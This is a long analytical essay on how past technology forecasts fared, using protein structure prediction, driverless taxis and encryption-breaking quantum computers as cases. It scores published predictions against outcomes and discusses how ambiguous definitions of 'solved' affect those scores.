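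Scores on the hardest proteins barely moved for another five years or so after the review. Dill and colleagues did list what remained to be done, including predicting large proteins and getting errors routinely below 3 ångströms. The error target would have made a good resolution criterion. AlphaFold2 roughly met it thirteen years later, when three-quarters of its predictions had a typical backbone error under 2.5 ångströms.

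The clearest dated forecast came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had competed in the 2018 round and done badly. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), an essay written just after the results, he said that if the new trend continued, researchers could call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", by which he meant an average score of about 85. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new ideas.

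The best predictions reached that level in 2020, so AlQuraishi's date was two years late. He gave no probability, so his forecast has no Brier score. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) gives the same four years and the same score of 85. The personal blogger, who drew on AlQuraishi's essay, counted two more jumps of the same size before scores would approach 100. KDnuggets probably drew on the essay too, so the three sources amount to one forecast.

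As in Go, the predicted date depended on which part of the trend a forecaster extended. The winning score rose by about 18 points in 2018. AlQuraishi put that at 1.8 times the recent average, which implies an earlier pace of about 10 points a round. Starting from 58 in 2018, a forecaster who expected 18 points a round would have predicted a score above 85 in 2022, and one who expected 10 would have predicted it in 2024. A forecaster looking at the scores in 2012 would have seen no upward trend to extend.

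AlQuraishi's essay also shows why he didn't expect faster progress. He thought other researchers had left the 2018 meeting a little too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once", and the company's engineering had produced a jump that it might not be able to repeat. He was roughly right about the other groups. In 2020 he wrote that the next-best team was about where he had expected the field to be by 2022. But he underestimated DeepMind, which had entered the field with about ten researchers, when the academic groups probably had a few hundred between them.

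In 2008 the organisers added a category for improving rough predictions by simulating the forces between atoms. They assumed that programs that learned from known structures could never reach atomic accuracy without this kind of physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2020 results suggest the assumption "was incorrect".

### Why there were so few forecasts

Few fields have been easier to survey for forecasts than protein structure prediction, because CASP had a numerical score, independent judges, a fixed timetable and a hundred or so teams of domain experts. The organisers could have asked each team how likely it was that any team's median score would pass 90 in the next round, and the outcome would have been known within months. They required every competitor to estimate the error in the position of each atom, but none of the 2020 categories covered forecasts of the field's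 progress. So a field can measure its progress carefully and reach one of its main goals without producing enough forecasts to show what its experts expected.

Competitors also knew little about each other's work. AlQuraishi complained that teams kept their discoveries secret until each round ended, so the field learned what was possible only once every two years. A few weeks before the 2018 results, the academic Jinbo Xu published a method that predicted distances between amino acids. According to AlQuraishi, some competitors expected Xu to win. They did not know that DeepMind had had the same idea and taken it further.

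### How surprised people were

Most of the evidence about expectations comes from what people said after the results. On November 30, 2020, CASP co-founder John Moult called the result "a big deal" in Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. *AI revolutions in biology* (2021) describes it as something "most of us did not expect to happen in our lifetimes". Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) reports that researchers had little reason to think the 2020 round would differ from earlier ones.

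These recollections probably exaggerate how pessimistic the field was. A well-known competitor wrote in 2018 that something like a solution was conceivable within about five years, and in 2007 Dill thought much of the problem was solved. People may also have had different thresholds in mind.

AlQuraishi gives a more detailed account in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), written within days of the conference. He says he heard in advance that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and guessed that its median score was about 80. A few days later he learned it was 92.4. When some people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not". He had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, though he had never written that down. His account is fairly credible because he had no obvious reason to make himself look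 worse.

If it is accurate, the size of his error depends heavily on the threshold. His forecast was two years too late for an average score of 85 and at least seven years too late for scores above 90. He had expected that once programs could get the overall shape right, the details would take several more years of work, but AlphaFold2 got both right in the same round.

His memory of the written forecast had also become vaguer. In 2018 he had specified an average of about 85, but in 2020 he recalled predicting a median between 70 and 90.

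### What counts as solved

CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), and DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) both used the word "solution". According to the more precise notes that came with the announcement, quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, AlphaFold2 had scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins. These were single proteins or parts of proteins, not complexes of several proteins. In 2021 CASP's organisers wrote that the problem was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins".

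AlQuraishi agreed that "solution" was a fair word, but he listed five problems that people call protein folding. They range from predicting the shape of one section of a protein to explaining how the chain moves as it folds. A forecast of when protein folding will be solved therefore depends on which problem the forecaster means.

| What "solved" requires | When it happened |
|---|---|
| The right overall fold for most single proteins | 2018 |
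| Experimental accuracy for most single proteins | 2020 |
| Experimental accuracy for complexes of proteins | Not by 2024 |
| All the main shapes of a protein that has several | Not by 2024 |
| An explanation of how the chain folds | Not by 2025 |

Few people celebrate the date in the first row. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that the 2018 results already solved the problem "as classically defined, for most targets", because the predicted folds were usually correct. But AlQuraishi wrote at the time that the field was "not there yet".

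Some critics of the 2020 announcement objected that AlphaFold2 relied on information about related proteins from other species, which a real protein does not need in order to fold. The organisers replied that in 2020, unlike in earlier rounds, scores on the hardest proteins did not fall when few relatives were known. But in DeepMind's larger tests, accuracy fell somewhat with fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some predictions from a single sequence were still very good. General-purpose AI systems depend more heavily on such data. In December 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) reported that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without them.

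Other critics said a solution had to explain the folding itself. Dill and colleagues had already separated three questions in 2007: which forces determine the shape, how the chain finds it so quickly, and how to predict the shape. AlphaFold2 answered only the last. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* (2022) accepts that prediction may be solved but says the question of how a protein folds is not, and *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) still treats prediction as only one part of the problem. AlQuraishi declined to forecast when the rest would be solved, writing that it might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

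Even "comparable to experiment" is hard to apply as a criterion, because the experimental structure can be wrong. For one protein on which AlphaFold2 scored badly in 2020, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. Under a strict rule based on the score, that would count as a failed prediction.

### The remaining parts

After the 2020 round, the organisers expected protein complexes to be the next problem solved. Accuracy on complexes improved enormously in 2022, then levelled off. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that a typical score in the 2024 round was about 0.8 out of 1 for predicting where the proteins in a complex touch. They think the limit set by experimental error is probably higher. Antibodies attached to their targets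 were especially difficult, and even the best predictions were poor for three of the eight cases.

Results were worse for molecules that take several shapes. The 2024 round had ten of these, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one had reasonably accurate predictions of a shape that nobody had seen before. Predictions for single proteins barely improved in 2024 because most were already as close to the measured structures as experimental error allowed.

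CASP described the 2024 results as a plateau in some key areas and made breakthroughs its main goal for the 2026 round, which ended with a conference in Rome. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes and antibodies. They give the team's rankings but no accuracy scores, so we can't tell from their report whether predictions of complexes have caught up with experiment.

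## Driverless cars: early promises and a threshold that arrived in parts

Driverless cars drew more recorded forecasts than protein research did, but there was no agreed measure of success. Throughout the 2010s, company leaders, engineers and transport researchers named dates for the arrival of a "self-driving car", but they meant different things by the term. By late 2026, people in 15 American cities could ride in a taxi with nobody at the wheel, but nobody could buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Most of the company leaders had named dates that were years too early. At least one well-known sceptic was also wrong, on the most natural reading of what he wrote.

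### Five events under one name

Engineers usually describe automation by the levels of SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks. A level 4 car never needs a driver to take over, but it works only within set limits, such as one part of a city in good weather. A level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. (Level 0 is ordinary driving.)

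These levels describe what a car can do, but many forecasts were about how many people would use driverless cars. At least five different thresholds had the same name.

| Threshold event | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel | Crossed in 2015 (Google, in Austin) |
| A paid driverless service in one district, open to anyone | Crossed in 2020 (Waymo, in suburbs of Phoenix) |
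| Driverless service in many cities | Ten US cities crossed in 2026, fifty not crossed |
| A car that can drive itself anywhere | Not crossed |
| Most new cars sold are driverless | Not crossed |

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and shares its parent company, Alphabet, took five years to go from one ride to serving one district, then more than five to reach ten cities. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026. In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

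A count of cities leaves out large differences between them. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco but only dozens in Denver. Cities also open in stages. Waymo took its first invited riders in Dallas in February 2026 and admitted everyone on August 4, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). A forecast of driverless taxis in Dallas by June would be correct only if invitation-only service counts. The stages are getting shorter. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo began admitting riders at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and it opened both cities to everyone on October 14.

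Chinese companies run services on a similar scale. Pony AI's stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports that the company had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and that its three newest models all carry paying passengers with no driver. Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese operator. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, gives it a "footprint" of 30 cities, but that seems to include places such as London, where it is only testing.

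A driverless taxi service can be withdrawn after it launches, whereas a Go program's victory over the world champion is permanent. On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road across Wuhan, the company's largest driverless market, apparently because of a system failure. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that the company suspended service throughout the city and restored it only in August, in some outer districts. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that about a hundred cars were involved and that Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months. The answer to whether Wuhan had driverless taxis therefore changed between March and June.

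Waymo paused its rides on American freeways in May 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that it halted them again across the country on November 17. Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026) reports that the California regulator had called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" after they drove into construction zones.

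### What people forecast

The table lists some of the best-known forecasts that named a date, grouped by who made them. Because they were chosen for their prominence, they can't show how often each group was right.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company leaders** | | | |
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can try a self-driving car within five years | Met in 2017, but with a safety driver on board |
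| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | 2013 | Nissan is ready to sell self-driving cars by 2020 | Missed |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His son will not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel in a taxi service in 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Driverless cars give most Lyft rides within five years | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A million self-driving Teslas on the road in 2020 | Missed |
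| **Engineers and researchers** | | | |
| Steven Shladover, University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | No car that can drive in every situation until about 2075 | Open |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | 2018 | No driverless taxi service in ten major US cities before 2025 | Right |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | None in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Very likely right |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | None with free choice of pick-up point, even in one major US city, before 2032 | Disputed |
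| **Polls of specialists** | | | |
| Automated Vehicles Symposium | 2014 | Full automation in 2030 or later (about half of those asked) | Open |
| McKinsey | 2023 | Robotaxis available on a large scale by 2030 | Open |

Brin did better than the other company leaders because he chose an easy threshold. His forecast came true with a few hundred invited riders in Phoenix, while Zimmer's required driverless cars all over the country. By 2020, Ghosn's company was selling cars that could steer themselves on a motorway, but the driver had to keep watching the road.

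The missed forecasts were typical of company leaders at the time. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reprints a chart of twenty forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none had come true, even late. He uses a strict definition of self-driving, so a more lenient judge might say that a few had.

Shladover, a transport engineer who had worked on automated driving for decades, was talking about level 5. His forecast of 2075 is compatible with events since, including the arrival of driverless taxis in 15 cities. So are the results of the symposium poll, which Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn ran among people who worked on automated vehicles. These specialists were right that general self-driving would not arrive by 2020, but nobody can yet tell whether their dates are too early or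 too late.

McKinsey's 2023 respondents, who worked in the industry, expected each level of automation to arrive two or three years later than respondents to a similar survey had expected in 2021. The expected dates had therefore slipped by at least as much time as had passed between the surveys.

### Brooks and his scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the most careful record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robots and space travel. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he did so because he saw "an immense amount of hype" about these fields. He has graded his forecasts every New Year since and intends to continue until 2050.

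Most of the entries say that an event will happen "no earlier than" some year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Brooks wrote, for example, that before 2024 no road would have a lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together at high speed. In 2024 he found no plans for such a lane anywhere, so he was right, but a forecast of "no earlier than 2100" would have passed the same test. His few "by" dates are a harder test. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and in the middle of 2026 he conceded, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks), that this was "in grave danger".

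His ten-city forecast was impressively close, since Waymo reached ten cities in 2026, a year after his earliest date. (Brooks also required that people could drive the same cars themselves at other times, which Waymo's passengers can't do. Taken literally, the event still hasn't happened.)

In the disputed forecast, Brooks said that 2032 was the earliest date for a driverless taxi service that picks passengers up and drops them off wherever they choose, even if only within part of one major US city. He gave no probability, but if he had put the chance of such a service before 2032 at 10%, his error would depend on what the service has to do.

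| What counts as the event | Has it happened? | Squared error for a 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can hail a car with nobody in it | Yes, in San Francisco in 2024 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| The car must also stop exactly where the passenger asks | No, in Brooks's experience | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, if still true when 2032 begins |
| No remote employee may ever help the car | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, if still true when 2032 begins |

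The same forecast can get either a very bad score or a nearly perfect one. Brooks acknowledged in January 2025 that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years earlier than he had forecast. He put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where people think a technology has arrived but companies haven't delivered what they promised. He objected that Waymo's cars rarely dropped him right at his house and, above all, that remote employees help cars that get stuck.

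Stricter definitions favour sceptical forecasts over optimistic ones. If a self-driving car must have nobody at the wheel and be open to everyone, Brin's forecast was three years too early instead of on time. If it must work without remote help, his forecast has still not come true.

Brooks wrote that companies don't advertise how often their driverless cars get remote help, but that "it is believed to be every few miles". Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. At an average of 15 miles per hour, a car would need such help about once every 13 hours of driving. The count may leave out requests that staff answer while the car is still moving, so Brooks could be partly right, but his figure looks too high.

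One reader went to the other extreme in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion that calvinfo started, accusing Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointing out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. But a disengagement in California's reports normally means that a test driver took control of the car, not that a remote employee answered a question. Another reader defended Brooks, saying he had always meant level 5. That can't be right for the 2032 forecast, because it allows for a restricted area and Brooks himself says that level 4 was implied.

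He also says that level 4 does not allow for remote helpers. The SAE standard does allow for them, at least in its 2021 edition, which distinguishes between driving a car remotely and advising one that is in a situation it can't handle. Waymo's staff give advice. They might tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, for example, but the car steers and brakes itself.

In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his rule, but only for the fifty-city forecast. He wrote that he would now count services with remote helpers because "the world has changed out from under me". The change put that forecast at little risk. He had expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten in 2026, and it grew to 15, but the 15 further cities on its list would bring it only to 30. If he applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 forecast too, he would have to mark it wrong.

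Others declared the sceptics right too soon. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's rival. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as having felt "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

### Why one good ride was not enough

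Google could show a convincing ride in 2015 because it chose the route and the day. A taxi service has to cope with whatever happens on millions of rides, and rare situations are hard to list in advance. Brooks describes a Waymo car that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep street, although the truck had a long load sticking out of the back. He stood in front of the car to stop it. He thought a human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

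The remote helpers are meant to deal with cases like this, but many cars can need them at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation that staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. A handful of demonstrations, or even a small service, would not have revealed this problem.

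Safety is also slow to prove. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a company's driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars are exactly that dangerous, the chance that they cover n miles without a death is e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which happens at 275 million miles.

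By October 2018 Waymo had driven about 10 million miles on public roads. No company could have had that kind of proof by 2020 or 2021, the years that many leaders named. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone, and at that rate it would reach 275 million in about two years. Regulators can learn something sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting even the slightest contact, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 collisions the quarter before.

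Individual accidents also delayed the industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road. Uber stopped its tests for months and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

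Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Cruise was not fully open with officials about the crash, and California suspended its permits. General Motors halted the service that year and closed the business in December 2024. A forecaster could have expected accidents, but not that one would put the leading company out of business.

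Even a service that works can lose money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter with no passenger. Remote staff, who also have to help empty cars, add to the cost.

In 2022, as investors were withdrawing from the industry, Pony AI's chief executive told staff that the first goal was to survive, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), a Chinese business report. Robotaxi revenue then fell from $9.0 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024, while the company's driverless-truck business brought in $40 million. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had also forecast when AI would be able to drive trucks. The equipment for Pony AI's latest robotaxis costs 70% less than before, and each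 car now covers its own running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but the company as a whole still makes a loss.

### Forecasts and fundraising

Company leaders had reasons to name early dates whether or not they believed them. Musk made his 2019 forecast at an event for investors, as Brooks notes in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion within about two weeks. Tesla was also selling car buyers a self-driving package that did not yet work. Brooks thinks many of them paid because Tesla had suggested that their cars would soon earn money as taxis.

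The leaders may still have been sincere. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which would be strange if it privately expected the technology to be decades away. Urmson said his team was committed to his date, so it was partly a goal for engineers. The published dates also reflect a selection effect, because a leader who expected driverless cars in 2035 would have had trouble attracting investors or engineers by saying so, and probably kept quiet. The published dates could then be too early on average even if all of them were honest.

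Waymo promised to open in five named cities in 2026, and it opened in all of them: Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. When it announced a $16 billion funding round in February, it also said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including some abroad. It was then serving six metropolitan areas, and by the end of October it had reached 15 US cities, an increase of about nine. This second promise is harder to check than the first, because "expand into" could include cities where Waymo has only begun testing.

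Pony AI also has an easily checked target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026, and it needed 732 more when the last quarter began. Morgan Stanley has estimated that China's fleet could grow to a million by 2035, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), but a longer forecast leaves more room for error.

A forecast with a short deadline and a definite number can still be wrong. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. Tesla had started there with about 30, each with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks took to mean 60.

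## Quantum computers that break encryption: forecasts still open

People who forecast driverless cars rarely agreed on what would count as one. Most forecasts about quantum computers and encryption share a clearer target, a machine that can break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. In the longest-running survey, the machine must do so within 24 hours. Specialists call such a machine a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. As far as is publicly known, nobody had built one by early December 2026, so most of the forecasts are still open. The few that have come due were for dates so early that even optimistic forecasters didn't expect a CRQC by then.

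### What the machine has to do

In RSA encryption, the owner of a key publishes a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. In RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits), and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for quantum computers to factor numbers by searching for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The number just below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number just above it, 50, shares the factor 5. With a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer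 to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and Shor's method uses this to find the length of the pattern without listing all the remainders.

Qubits lose their information easily. Engineers therefore spread the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and keep checking them for errors. This helps only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold, and the lower the rate, the fewer physical qubits each logical qubit needs. A better algorithm needs fewer logical qubits or fewer steps. The arrival date of a quantum computer that can break encryption therefore depends on how many physical qubits engineers can build, how often those qubits fail, and how efficient the algorithms and error-correcting codes become.

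The evidence that no quantum computer can yet break widely used encryption is indirect. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency was still urging the owners of national security systems to replace their encryption before "future machines" could expose their data. A government that had built such a machine might keep it secret, so this threshold could be crossed years before anyone could score the forecasts.

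### The forecasts in order

The mathematician Michele Mosca made the earliest well-known numerical forecast. His 2015 paper, *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, put the chance of somebody breaking RSA-2048 at 1/7 by 2026 and 1/2 by 2031.

In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that a quantum computer able to break encryption would be highly unexpected within the next decade. The committee gave no probability, and that decade has two years left. In *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020), RAND said that machines that can break codes could be available between 2032 and 2035.

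In the same year, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel forecast a much later date by extrapolating trends. They combined the qubit counts and error rates of existing machines into one measure and projected its growth forward. They put the chance that a machine could factor RSA-2048 before 2039 at less than 5%, even if qubit counts and error rates both kept improving exponentially. By contrast, half of the 22 experts in a 2019 survey had thought such a machine likely by about 2035.

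That survey was the first in a yearly series that Mosca and the physicist Marco Piani run for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk. The series is the best record available because its main question has stayed the same. Each expert estimates how likely it is that someone will build, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours. For each of these fixed-year questions, the experts choose from seven answers, such as "under 5%" or "about 50%". The surveyors then publish two averages, one using the lowest probability each answer allows and one using the highest.

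| Edition | Experts who answered | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46 | 2–9% | 17–33% | 38% or more |
| 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 31–55% |
| 2023 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 33% or more |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% |

Some of these figures come from applying the surveyors' method to the published counts of answers. The latest are from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

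The averages hide wide disagreement. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) quotes one expert who put the odds of breaking RSA within ten years at "near-zero", while two others on the panel chose "over 95%". Another capped every answer at 50%, expecting that in 20 to 25 years someone would have either built such a computer or found out what prevents it.

Mosca is also chief executive of evolutionQ, which runs the surveys and sells services and products for protecting data against quantum computers. The company declares this interest in the 2024 edition. Forecasts of an early date are good for its business, and many of the experts work for companies or laboratories that need funding to build the machines. But the surveyors have kept the wording constant and published the counts of answers, so it is hard for them to bias the results except through their choice of experts.

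In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein bet that a quantum computer would publicly break RSA-2048 by 2032. In November 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer (one that corrects its own errors as it runs) would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. That threshold is much easier to reach, since a fault-tolerant machine that used the algorithm to factor 15 would meet it.

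Bashir (2025), writing for a cryptocurrency news site, reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also moved their date for a quantum computer factoring an "RSA number" from 2052 to 2034. The RSA numbers are a published list of factoring challenges, and the smallest has only 330 binary digits, so this date doesn't apply to RSA-2048 either.

### Scoring what has come due

The five-year forecasts from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 surveys have now reached their end dates. The 2021 panel seems to have answered around the middle of that year. *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) gives the counts for that panel.

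| Answer for the next five years | Experts | Lowest probability allowed | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 25 | 0% | 1% |
| Under 5% | 11 | 1% | 5% |
| Under 30% | 9 | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Average of all 46 | | 1.9% | 9.1% |

Since the event did not happen, the squared error of the average forecast is between 0.019² (0.0004) and 0.091² (0.008). The upper averages were lower in 2019 and 2020 than in 2021, so the largest possible errors were smaller too. These scores are excellent, but the "no change" forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0.

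The three panels also amount to only one test. If nobody had such a machine in 2026, nobody had one in 2024 or 2025, so the three outcomes could not have differed much. In addition, 21 experts answered all three surveys. The scores show little more than that the experts did not expect the machine far too early.

Mosca gave a 1/7 chance that a quantum computer would break encryption by his first date, the end of this month. If none does, his squared error will be (1/7)², or 0.02. That outcome would be only weak evidence for favouring a sceptic who gave a 1% chance. It was 6/7 likely on Mosca's view and 99% likely on the sceptic's, so the likelihood ratio is (6/7) / 0.99, or about 0.87. A reader who began by thinking the two equally credible should then give Mosca's view a 46% chance of being the better one, down from 50%. About five independent misses of this kind would halve the odds in his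 favour. A success by the deadline would be much stronger evidence, since it was about 14 times as likely on Mosca's view as on the sceptic's.

The miss matters so little because Mosca put most of his probability later. Spread evenly, 1/7 by 2026 is a chance of about 1.4% a year. His two figures then imply that, if the machine has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives between 2027 and 2031 is

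(1/2 − 1/7) / (1 − 1/7) = 5/12, or about 42%.

That is about 10% a year. Mosca may no longer hold this view, and his own panels have been more cautious. The same calculation on the 2021 panel's averages gives 15–26% for the five years to 2031. So the end of 2031 will be a much better test of his forecast than the end of 2026.

Sevilla and Riedel also gave less than a 5% chance to a nearer milestone, a proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation before 2026 on superconducting hardware, the type that Google and IBM build. In late 2024 Google announced that a logical qubit on its Willow chip had survived more than twice as long as the best of its physical qubits. Willow protected stored information but didn't compute with it, so strictly the forecast was right, with a squared error of at most 0.0025. A judge who counted Willow as reaching the milestone would give them an error of at least (0.05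 − 1)², or 0.90.

The Global Risk Institute surveys had the same difficulty. In 2021 Mosca and Piani asked experts when someone would demonstrate a single logical qubit in a scalable design, and most respondents thought it was quite close. But several experts objected that the question did not specify an error rate, or that nobody can know whether a design scales until someone scales it. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022*, Mosca and Piani (2022) therefore let each expert choose a milestone to forecast. One chose a logical qubit that merely broke even with its physical ones, and another chose repeated error correction and operations on 10 to 100 logical qubits. This avoided the argument over definitions, but the whole panel's forecasts could no longer be tested against a common outcome.

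### Why the ten-year figure fell and then jumped

The upper ten-year average fell from about 33% in 2021 to 27% in 2022, rose slowly to 34% in 2024, and then jumped to 49%. Some of this reflects real changes of mind. Mosca and Piani suspected that the 2021 answers had been "extra optimistic", at a time of growing investment and ambitious company plans. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, they attributed the dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter venture capital and a post-pandemic pause in some research programmes.

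The experts had technical reasons too. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* quotes the physicist Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, who said the field was "slightly behind schedule" because error correction had not yet broken even. Another expert thought the leading type of superconducting qubit would soon become too hard to scale. By the 2025 survey, Willow had passed the break-even point, machines that use neutral atoms as qubits had improved quickly, and new papers had greatly reduced the estimated size of the machine needed to break encryption.

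The ten-year question also refers to a later date each year. In 2021 it covered the period to 2031, and in 2025 the period to 2035. An expert whose expected date never changed would therefore give a higher answer every year. One member of the 2023 panel had deliberately given about the same answers since 2019, and pointed out that this pushed the projected date back each time.

The 2025 record looks less dramatic when forecasts are compared for the same calendar years. The 2021 panel's low average was 38% for 2036, while the 2025 panel's was 28% for 2035. The one-year gap explains only about four points of that difference. Even after the largest jump in the series, the experts were less confident about the mid-2030s than the 2021 panel had been. Their forecasts had reversed most of the earlier decline, but the report's statement that the timeline "has accelerated" is true only in comparison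 with the years just before.

Changes in the panel account for some of the movement. Between 2019 and 2021 the whole panel's average ten-year estimate rose, but it fell among the 21 experts who answered every time. In 2022 the whole panel's estimate dropped, while the 20 experts who had answered every survey considered the ten-year date more likely than in any earlier edition, judging by their average position on the seven-step scale rather than a probability. The 2022 drop may therefore reflect changes in who answered more than changes of opinion.

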